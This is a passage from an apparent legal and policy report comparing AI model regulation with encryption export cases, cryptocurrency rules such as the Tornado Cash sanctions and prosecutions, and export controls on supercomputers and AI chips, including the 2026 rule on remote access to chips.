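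*Corley* helps a government that wants to restrict AI models more than any of the encryption cases do, because it allowed a ban on publication. But in *Corley*, Congress had written down what was forbidden and a judge applied the prohibition after hearing both sides, whereas Bernstein had to ask an official for permission under a vague standard. A statute banning the release of models with a defined dangerous ability would be closer to the law in *Corley*. A system in which officials decide case by case which models a company may release would have the features that troubled Fletcher, although her opinion was withdrawn and is not binding.

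### From source code to weights

Model weights are harder to fit into these cases than source code, because training produces them and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. Fletcher's reasoning depended on evidence that people in the field wrote source code for one another to read, and no comparable evidence exists for weights. Weights are closer to object code than to source code, and in one respect they are even further from ordinary writing, since object code is a translation of something a person wrote.

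The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued along these lines in a 2024 essay for Lawfare, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He distinguished weights from source code because people do not use weights to communicate ideas to each other. Nelson's point about users also applies to weights, since most people who download them want to run the model, and far fewer want to study the numbers.

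The case for protection starts with researchers, who examine weights to find out how a model represents facts or why it refuses a request, and change particular numbers to test their explanations. They may release the weights with a paper so that others can check the results, and no description in English could replace them for that purpose. Most people can't read weights, but most can't read a musical score or Snuffle's source code either, and neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* made protection depend on how many people could. The Supreme Court also said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, that creating and distributing information is speech. On that view, it should not matter much that a machine produced the numbers. The EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, has raised similar concerns about the June 2026 order.

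Both sides have a point, because people publish weights for different reasons. A court could easily find that a university group communicates something when it releases a small model to accompany a paper. It could be less sympathetic to a company that releases a model with no research, only to attract customers. But the file and the harm from its misuse might be the same in both cases, so a rule that depended on the publisher's motive would do little for safety.

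For this reason, the decisive argument would probably be about the level of scrutiny. Suppose weights count as speech and a rule restricts them only because of what the model can do. Under *Junger*, the government would need evidence that the model adds to a real danger and that restricting it would reduce that danger. If people could download a similar model from a foreign developer, the government would struggle to show that its rule did so. Under *Karn*, the foreign model would not matter, because Richey left such judgments to the President.

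Courts do not always defer so readily to the executive on national security. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop federal agencies from using its products. The judge was willing to examine the evidence for that decision, and the court described the government's record as "slim". The dispute was about government contracts and purchases, so it is not a precedent on model weights.

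### Training code, weights and hosted access

The First Amendment argument for sharing an AI model is strongest when a developer shares training code, the program that produces the weights. Programmers write and read this code, and it explains a method. Like Snuffle without its hash function, it does little by itself, because a user needs data and a great deal of computing power to turn it into a capable model. The government would therefore have the most difficulty restricting the item that is least dangerous on its own.

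Publishing the weights gives users a working model, so the government has more reason to regulate the publication and the developer has a weaker claim to be explaining anything. Customers who buy hosted access receive only the model's answers, so the provider can't easily argue that it is publishing its research and would have to claim that the answers are speech.

Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that it generally should, largely because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that it does not, because nobody intends to communicate the particular words a model generates. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a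 chatbot, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. These arguments concern output, so they could succeed or fail without settling whether someone may publish weights. No reported US decision had settled that question by early October 2026.

Mayer Brown describes the June 2026 order as extending export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them. Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, so the order did not stop a publication of the kind Bernstein and Junger had planned. But it did let officials decide whether to grant permission. Commerce imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security, a legal-analysis site, notes that the government does not make these letters public and that earlier ones dealt with specific foreign parties. If a court decided that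 a model's answers are speech, a private letter requiring permission to provide them would be open to much the same objection as the old encryption licences.

### Published software under the export rules

A developer who publishes weights may not need a constitutional defense, because the EAR exclude most published software and technology. Posting something on a public website counts as publication if anyone may obtain it and redistribute it. The Ninth Circuit noted in 1999 that Bernstein could not rely on this exclusion, as exporters of other software could, because his software was for encryption. The rules still set special conditions for encryption, and since 2020 they have also covered some files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

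Under the exclusion for published material, a company may need a licence to send controlled weights privately to one foreign customer, but may not need one to release the same file to the whole world. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule on the weights of the largest models also left out published weights, though the department abandoned the rule that May. The exclusion does not cover hosted models, because their weights stay secret. Some downloadable models could also fall outside it if their licences restrict who may pass them on.

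The exclusion is a regulation, so Commerce could amend it so that powerful models no longer qualify, as it did for gun files. That would raise the constitutional question again, in a case closer to *Bernstein* than the June order was, because the government would be stopping people from posting a file on the internet.

### Informational materials and the Legion lawsuit

Congress has also limited the President's power over information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict foreign trade in a declared emergency, but the Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the use of that power to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The amendment covers these materials in any format, including publications, films, compact discs and news feeds. The Export Control Reform Act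 of 2018, the main legal basis for the EAR today, generally applies the same limit to export controls.

In 2020, two federal judges issued preliminary rulings blocking restrictions that President Trump had imposed on the video app TikTok under emergency powers, partly because the Berman Amendment protects the informational materials that users exchange on it. Those rulings did not protect TikTok from a separate law, passed by Congress in 2024, that required its Chinese owner to sell it. The Supreme Court upheld that law under intermediate scrutiny in January 2025, after assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied, much as Richey had in *Karn*.

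Legion LegalTech, a US company that builds software for lawyers, sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June 2026. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that the company's developers include Canadians working from Canada, and that it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company accuses the government of exceeding its powers under both the 2018 export law and the emergency act.

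The Berman Amendment fits that argument well in one respect. When a developer in Canada asks Fable a question, text crosses the border, and text is the most ordinary kind of informational material. The government can respond that it is regulating a computing service and that the text is only a by-product. It can also rely on the amendment's exception for certain national-security controls, but that exception refers to sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so its present scope is open to dispute. It can also cite the Treasury's sanctions rules, which have long treated the amendment as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. A model's weights would meet that condition, but its answer to a new question would not.

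Legion is also poorly placed to raise a free-speech claim because it is a customer. It would have to rely on a right to receive information, whereas Karn, Bernstein and Junger all wanted to publish something themselves. Anthropic had the more direct claim but did not bring this suit, and its spokesperson thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. No reported ruling had decided Legion's claims by early October 2026. Commerce has eased its restrictions, which could leave the court with nothing to decide, as the January 2000 rules did in Bernstein's case.

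## Cryptocurrency: rules for companies, and software that no company runs

Bitcoin has no owner whom a government could order to shut it down. Its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, released the software in January 2009 and stopped taking part about two years later. But most people who hold cryptocurrency bought it with ordinary money and want to be able to convert it back, and they usually need an exchange for that. Most governments therefore regulated the exchanges rather than the protocol.

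### Duties on exchanges

US rules for cryptocurrency companies began in March 2013 with guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of money-laundering rules for financial firms. Under the guidance, people who use virtual currency to buy things have no special duties. A business that exchanges it for dollars or for other virtual currency is a money transmitter, like a company that wires cash abroad, so it has to register, run a programme against money laundering, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

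In May 2019 FinCEN explained how this applied to newer kinds of business. It classified wallet providers mainly by who controls the coins. A company that holds its customers' private keys is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies software for self-custody is not. FinCEN drew a similar line for mixers, which hide where coins came from by pooling many people's money. Someone who accepts coins and sends out others is a money transmitter, but someone who only publishes mixing software is not, because they are supplying a tool.

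The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended a banking rule to cryptocurrency companies in June 2019. Under this "travel rule", if a customer of one exchange sends coins worth $1,000 or more to a customer of another, the first exchange must pass on both people's names and wallet addresses, along with details that identify the sender. Both companies can then check the names against sanctions lists. The exchanges need a separate channel for this information because the blockchain doesn't carry it. If the recipient uses self-custody, there is no company to receive the information.

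The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023, came into effect in stages during 2024. A company authorised in one member state can serve customers in all of them, but it must keep their assets separate from its own and meet rules on capital and market abuse. A companion regulation applies the travel rule to transfers of any size between companies. MiCA's preamble exempts fully decentralised services that have no intermediary, but does not define "fully decentralised".

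In the United States, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025. It covers payment stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and publish a monthly breakdown of these reserves. They must also be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. The Act's definition of a service provider excludes protocols and self-custody software. The Act takes effect no later than January 2027.

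Congress has not passed similar rules for the rest of the market. The CLARITY Act would divide oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments such as shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Castro and Kim (2026) point out in *Pass the framework, test the restrictions* that a company may know how the law classifies its token but not which licence or custodian it needs, so the bill was meant to settle these matters together. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. In the Senate, it needed 60 votes to proceed on 15 September 2026 and got 49, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation*. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) attributes the defeat to Democrats and a handful of Republicans.

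Democratic negotiators said they blocked the bill over ethics rules for Trump's own cryptocurrency holdings, according to the finanzen.net article *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert*. The dispute had little to do with whether exchanges should have duties. The SEC had already proposed its own rules in August, which would exempt some tokens from registration. But its chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that month that only a statute would last, because a later administration could reverse an agency's rules.

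### Compliance and illicit volume

Many countries have passed laws on cryptocurrency companies without fully meeting the FATF's standards. In its June 2025 review, the FATF rated 40 of 138 jurisdictions as largely compliant, up from 32 a year earlier. Of the 117 jurisdictions that answered its survey and did not prohibit such companies, 85 had passed a travel rule law. These figures reflect legislation more than what exchanges do each day.

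That gap was wide at Binance, the largest exchange, which pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking US money-laundering and sanctions law and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. FinCEN found that it had failed to report over 100,000 suspicious transactions. Binance had long claimed to have no headquarters, but it had American customers and needed access to the banking system, so the authorities could put pressure on it. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, and Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

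Estimates of illicit cryptocurrency volume vary widely. Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain-tracing tools, estimated in January 2026 that illicit addresses had received at least $154 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the volume it could attribute. Most of the increase from the previous year came from sanctioned entities, many of them linked to Russia. The company regularly revises its estimates upwards as it identifies more addresses. It first estimated the 2024 total at about $41 billion, then raised it to about $59 billion a year later. Its estimates exclude most drug money and other proceeds of ordinary crime that people convert into cryptocurrency, because the blockchain contains no record of the crime.

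Academic studies disagree even more widely. *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) estimated that 46% of bitcoin transactions up to 2017 involved illegal activity. It started from addresses with known links to illegal trade and inferred others from how they transacted. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) put illegal transactions, scams and gambling together at under 3% of volume. It also found that about 90% of the recorded volume had no real economic purpose, much of it people moving coins between their own addresses. This inflates the total, so illegal activity can look tiny as a percentage of it. None of these figures measures how much crime the duties on exchanges prevented, since nobody knows how much would have occurred without them.

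### China's mining ban

China tried to stop the activity itself, starting with mining, the process by which computers add new blocks to Bitcoin's blockchain. A miner gathers transactions into a block and keeps changing a number in it until the block's hash falls below a target *T*. Hashes are 256 bits long, so each attempt succeeds with probability *T* / 2^256. If all the miners together make *R* attempts per second, the average time to find a block is

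*t* = 2^256 / (*T* × *R*).

Bitcoin's software adjusts the mining target every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes. If half the miners disappear, blocks take twice as long until the next adjustment makes the target easier to hit and restores the usual pace.

In May 2021 China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining and trading, citing financial risk, and provincial governments closed mines over the following weeks. That September ten Chinese agencies declared cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Mines were much easier to find than users, because they filled warehouses with machines and consumed a great deal of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power:

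| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Cambridge based these estimates on the internet addresses of miners in a few large mining pools, groups that share work and rewards. Miners can disguise their location, and the researchers thought that many in China had kept mining secretly behind foreign addresses. The zero for August 2021 is therefore probably too low. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that China again had about 14% of the world total.

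The ban moved much of the industry out of China, but it did not stop Bitcoin. In July 2021 the software reduced the mining difficulty by about 28%, the largest cut in its history, and by the end of the year total mining power had recovered. Although China had hosted almost half the industry, it could not end mining on its own because other countries welcomed the machines.

### How Tornado Cash worked

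Tornado Cash was a mixer on Ethereum, a blockchain that supports smart contracts. No company ran its central part. Ethereum's record is as public as Bitcoin's, so anyone who learns who owns an address can see every payment made from it. Some people used Tornado Cash for ordinary privacy. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court opinion on the sanctions, mentions a man who donated to Ukraine's war effort and did not want Russian hackers to trace the gift to him.

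Each Tornado Cash pool accepted deposits of a single size, such as 1 or 100 ether, Ethereum's currency. Because the deposits were identical, their amounts revealed nothing. A deposit and withdrawal worked as follows:

1. The user's software picked two secret random numbers, *k* and *r*, and computed the hash *C* = *H*(*k*, *r*). It sent *C* to the pool with the coins, and the contract added *C* to a public list.
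2. Later, usually from a new address, the user sent the contract a second hash, *N* = *H*(*k*), and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the proof showed that the user knew a *k* and *r* that produced some entry on the list, and that the same *k* produced *N*.
3. The contract checked the proof, made sure that nobody had used *N* before, and paid out the coins. Checking *N* stopped anyone from withdrawing the same deposit twice.

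An observer could see every *C* and every *N* but could not match them. If 1,000 people each had one deposit in a pool, the chance of correctly guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from was one in 1,000. In practice, careless users made the match easier to guess, for example by withdrawing within minutes of depositing.

Every withdrawal also required a network fee, and a user who sent ether to a new address to pay it would create the kind of link that the mixer was meant to remove. Third parties called relayers solved this by paying the fee and deducting it, plus a commission, from the withdrawal, without ever having custody of the user's coins.

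At first, the developers could change the pool contracts. In 2020 they held what they called a trusted setup ceremony, in which more than 1,100 people contributed to the random data behind the proof system. The developers then gave up their power to update the pools. According to Willett, at least twenty contracts became permanently unalterable. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on other parts of the project, but not on the pools. An attacker who seized control of the voting system in May 2023 gained no power over the pools.

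### The sanctions and their effects

On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash to its main sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) stated that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The $7 billion seems to have been close to the total that had ever passed through the mixer, including honest users' money. Elliptic, a blockchain-tracing company, put the identifiable proceeds of crime at about $1.5 billion.

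The Treasury also complained that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls against money laundering. Nobody could add controls to the pools by then, though the developers could still change the website through which most people used them. In April 2022 the developers had made the website reject sanctioned addresses, but people could still send transactions to the pools directly. As an example of earlier action against mixers, the Treasury cited a $60 million penalty that FinCEN had imposed on a mixer's owner in 2020.

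Companies reacted to the sanctions at once. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed Tornado Cash's pages and restored them only after OFAC clarified that Americans could still copy and discuss the code. The project's main websites went offline, and some exchanges began blocking transactions involving the sanctioned addresses.

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured use of the pools up to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. Cryptocurrency prices were also falling in 2022, which may explain part of the drop, but use fell immediately after the announcement.

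The sanctions had less effect on how well the mixer could hide a payment, because that depends on how many deposits are waiting in a pool, not only on how often people use it. After an initial rush to withdraw, the amounts in most pools climbed above their earlier levels, but not in the 100-ether pool, which held most of the money. That matters because large-scale launderers need large pools. At ether's price in the spring of 2022, moving $455 million through the 100-ether pool took well over a thousand deposits. Brownworth and colleagues also found far fewer new addresses using the pools, which weakened users' privacy. By August 2024 use was rising again, according to the headline of Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024).

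Tornado Cash also depended on other people to add its transactions to the blockchain. On Ethereum, specialised firms called builders usually assemble the blocks, and twelve of them accounted for about 79% of blocks in the study's sample. If the sanctions had led all builders to refuse Tornado Cash transactions, the pools could have become very hard to use, but the share of blocks containing these transactions generally rose. After a trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, however, several large builders stopped including the transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still contained them.

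Brownworth and colleagues conclude that resistance to censorship on Ethereum is fragile. They also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions carried lower fees on average than other blocks, and inferred that the builders who still included these transactions acted out of philosophical conviction. The lower fees suggest that money was not the motive, but a foreign builder, or one who doubted that the sanctions applied to builders, might have seen no reason to stop. The study could not identify the builders' nationalities, so it measured their cooperation with the sanctions rather than their compliance with US law.

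### Whether anyone can own the pools

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury with financial support from Coinbase, a US exchange. They lost in the trial court but won in November 2024 at the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two other states. The emergency powers act that OFAC relied on lets the President block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The deciding question was whether the unalterable contracts were property.

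Judge Don Willett read "property" in its ordinary sense, as something a person can own, and ownership normally includes a right to exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, and North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

The Treasury's own regulations defined property more broadly, to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett held that a smart contract is not a legal contract, because a contract needs at least two parties and here there was only software on the other side. He rejected the trial court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, through which an owner can make a standing offer to customers, because the owner can unplug the machine. He also held that the pools were a tool people used to perform a service, rather than a service themselves.

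The ruling concerned the limits of a 1977 statute and left open whether the government may ever restrict such software. Willett called the concern about foreign money laundering legitimate and said that Congress could update the law. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could sanction. The ruling did not protect contracts that somebody can still alter, including the register of relayers. Developers who keep some control over their software are therefore less protected by it than those who give up all control. This gives them an incentive to make harmful software impossible to stop, although they may then be unable to fix its faults.

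The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, referred to "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions on evolving technology. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot. The users wanted a judgment that would stop the Treasury from listing Tornado Cash again. In April the court ruled the sanctions unlawful and barred their enforcement.

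### Prosecuting the people behind mixers

Prosecutors could still charge the developers, whatever the status of the code. In August 2023 they charged Roman Storm, a US citizen who had co-founded Tornado Cash, and his Russian colleague Roman Semenov, whom they have not arrested. The prosecution's case against Storm relied on the parts of Tornado Cash that people had continued to run, including the website and the relayer system, and on evidence that he knew criminals were using the pools. Storm replied that he never controlled anyone's money and could not have stopped the criminals. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan rejected his argument that the charges punished him for speech.

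In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The offence's name is misleading here, because prosecutors had dropped the claim that he failed to register and relied instead on a part of the law about transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime. The jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction, but she had not ruled by October 2026. A retrial on the undecided charges was due to begin in April 2027.

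The conviction is in tension with FinCEN's 2019 guidance, under which someone who only supplies mixing software is not a money transmitter, and with the Justice Department's own policy. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior official announced that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers never hold users' money. Failla will have to address how much control over money the law requires. In another case, the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had exchanged bitcoin for about $130,000 in cash at meetings with an undercover agent. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* presents that ruling as a broad reading of the law, but the man had handled the money himself.

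Dutch judges were less receptive to the argument that software can run by itself. In May 2024 they convicted Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court reasoned that the mixer did exactly what its makers had designed it to do, so they were responsible for the results and for choosing to make it unstoppable. Pertsev has appealed.

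Mixers that hold their customers' coins raise fewer difficulties. According to The Rage, a news site that covers financial privacy, the US government claimed that Bitcoin Fog had processed close to $336 million, including $78 million connected to online drug markets. Its operator, Roman Sterlingov, was sentenced to twelve and a half years in 2024. He appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in September 2026. The hearing had focused on where prosecutors could try him, not on whether running such a mixer counts as transmitting money.

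The government has also dropped a plan to watch mixers through banks and exchanges. In October 2023 FinCEN proposed that financial firms report any transaction they suspected of involving a foreign mixer. Critics objected that the rule would treat ordinary privacy as suspicious. The Treasury withdrew the proposal in October 2026. Exchanges must still report suspicious transactions under the general rules.

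Fraud law has a similar gap. In November 2026 a judge acquitted two brothers who had taken about $25 million by tricking automated trading programs on Ethereum. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that prosecutors needed to prove a materially false statement. The brothers had placed bait transactions and exploited a software flaw, but the judge found they had made no such statement to the traders.

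### What carries over to AI

An AI company that offers hosted access is much like a cryptocurrency exchange, because every request passes through it. A legislature could require it to check identities, keep records and report suspicious use, and the Binance case suggests that governments can enforce such duties even against a company that tries to avoid having a headquarters. The long delay before that case suggests that legal duties achieve little until somebody inspects the company.

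A rule for AI hosts would miss more of the people who avoid those hosts than a rule for cryptocurrency exchanges does. A thief who avoids exchanges at first will probably need one later to turn the coins into spendable money, and the blockchain records where the coins go in the meantime. Someone who runs an open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall, does not have to return to any company and leaves no public record of what they asked it to do.

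The *Van Loon* ruling would give little direct help to an AI company trying to escape sanctions law. Nobody could exclude others from the Tornado Cash pools, but a company can exclude others from a model's weights by keeping them secret. The ruling does show that a statute about persons and property can fail to cover software that nobody owns or runs. The sanctions still reduced use of Tornado Cash for a time, because the websites, exchanges and builders around the pools had owners.

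AI models differ from cryptocurrency software because nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights, the way they can with a smart contract's code. Anyone could read the code of a Tornado Cash pool and work out how it would respond to any transaction. Even a costly error in a smart contract is in the published code from the start.

This difference also affects developer liability. Storm knew what his program did, so his trial was about what he knew of its users and whether he had conspired with them. The developer of an AI model may not know what it can do until testers or customers find out. A law that punishes only developers who knowingly assist a crime would not cover a developer who never checked what the model could do, unless the law also required testing before release.

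## Export controls on fast computers and AI chips

Encryption software such as PGP ran on ordinary home computers, so once people abroad had the program, the US government had nothing left to withhold. Training a frontier AI model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can design or manufacture. Large clusters of these chips are also hard to hide, for the same reasons that Chinese officials could find Bitcoin mines. Many supporters of AI controls conclude that governments can use hardware to control AI in a way they could not with encryption. The United States tried something similar with fast computers in the 1990s, and it worked badly.

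### Limits on fast computers, 1992 to 2002

The Commerce Department used to rate computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and require a licence to export any machine above a set figure. Officials worried that other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes or direct battles. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain that the controls were fairly simple at first because the world had only a few supercomputers and US firms made almost all of them.

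From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy without a licence, and countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The figures from 1996 onwards are for that tier:

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
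| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, and more than fifteenfold between July 1999 and January 2002 alone. It rose partly because processors kept getting faster. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. If Commerce had kept the 1992 figure, it would have needed to license nearly every computer in the shops. According to GAO (1998), a 1995 Stanford study for the government had warned that controls on machines below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive to enforce and would damage the credibility of export controls in general.

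The other reason was clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers to share one large calculation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines. Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit was 28,000. One computer facility in India that Commerce had listed as a risk for weapons development was advertising its own cluster design.

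Clusters weren't a perfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters could not match a stand-alone machine. The government may also have raised the limit too early. It justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell machines near 190,000 MTOPS. GAO investigators contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys made one. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted a higher limit. Defense officials said they had based the figure on the market and on what they believed they could control, not on what military work the computers could do. So the limits rose partly because ordinary hardware had already passed them, and partly because officials accepted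 the industry's prediction that it soon would.

Buyers also found ways around the licences. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory and agreed to move them only after two years of negotiation. In China, US officials had to inspect exported computers on the Chinese government's schedule, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding.

The Commerce Department's annual review of its controls, *High Performance Computers* (2002), reported that limits on the most advanced models were not particularly hard to enforce, because a few companies made these machines in small numbers. Enforcement became difficult once manufacturers were selling equally fast machines to the mass market. Today's AI chips are fairly similar to those advanced models in that few companies make them, but they sell in much larger numbers than supercomputers did.

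### How the rules measure an AI chip

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how quickly they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the US company that designs most AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to China because their data connections were slower.

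BIS closed this gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it dropped the test for data connections and added one for performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area. This stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, because Chinese buyers had been using middlemen in other countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said the aim was to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military.

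The rules measure speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of multiply-accumulate operations. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by *b* gives it the same score at either length.

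Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832, which is more than three times the 2023 rule's main limit of 4,800.

The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and Macau, and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and require the buyer to screen remote users.

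### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could use the chips without owning them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there could rent Chinese customers time on the chips over the internet. This appeared to be legal, because BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity does not send its customer any goods, software or technology. Hosted access to an AI model raises the same difficulty.

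BIS changed its position with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Russia, Iran, Macau or one of 19 other countries under US arms embargoes. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives just under 758, so that many H100s exceed the threshold. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

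| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The rule counts all the computing that these customers receive at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. The MTOPS limits had applied to one machine at a time, so buyers could get around them by clustering machines. A customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected providers, but combining them for one training run could make the providers' data centres count as linked.

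Exporters have to investigate their customers' customers, and should obtain evidence that a data centre checks who owns and controls the companies renting its chips. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the requirement also applies after delivery, so a data centre may need a licence to start serving Chinese customers with chips it already has. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

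The same rule requires a licence for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company. It also formally repeals the January 2025 rule that included a control on model weights. The new restriction does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

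The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the 2018 export law lets BIS regulate computing as a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have granted this power, but Congress had not passed it. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

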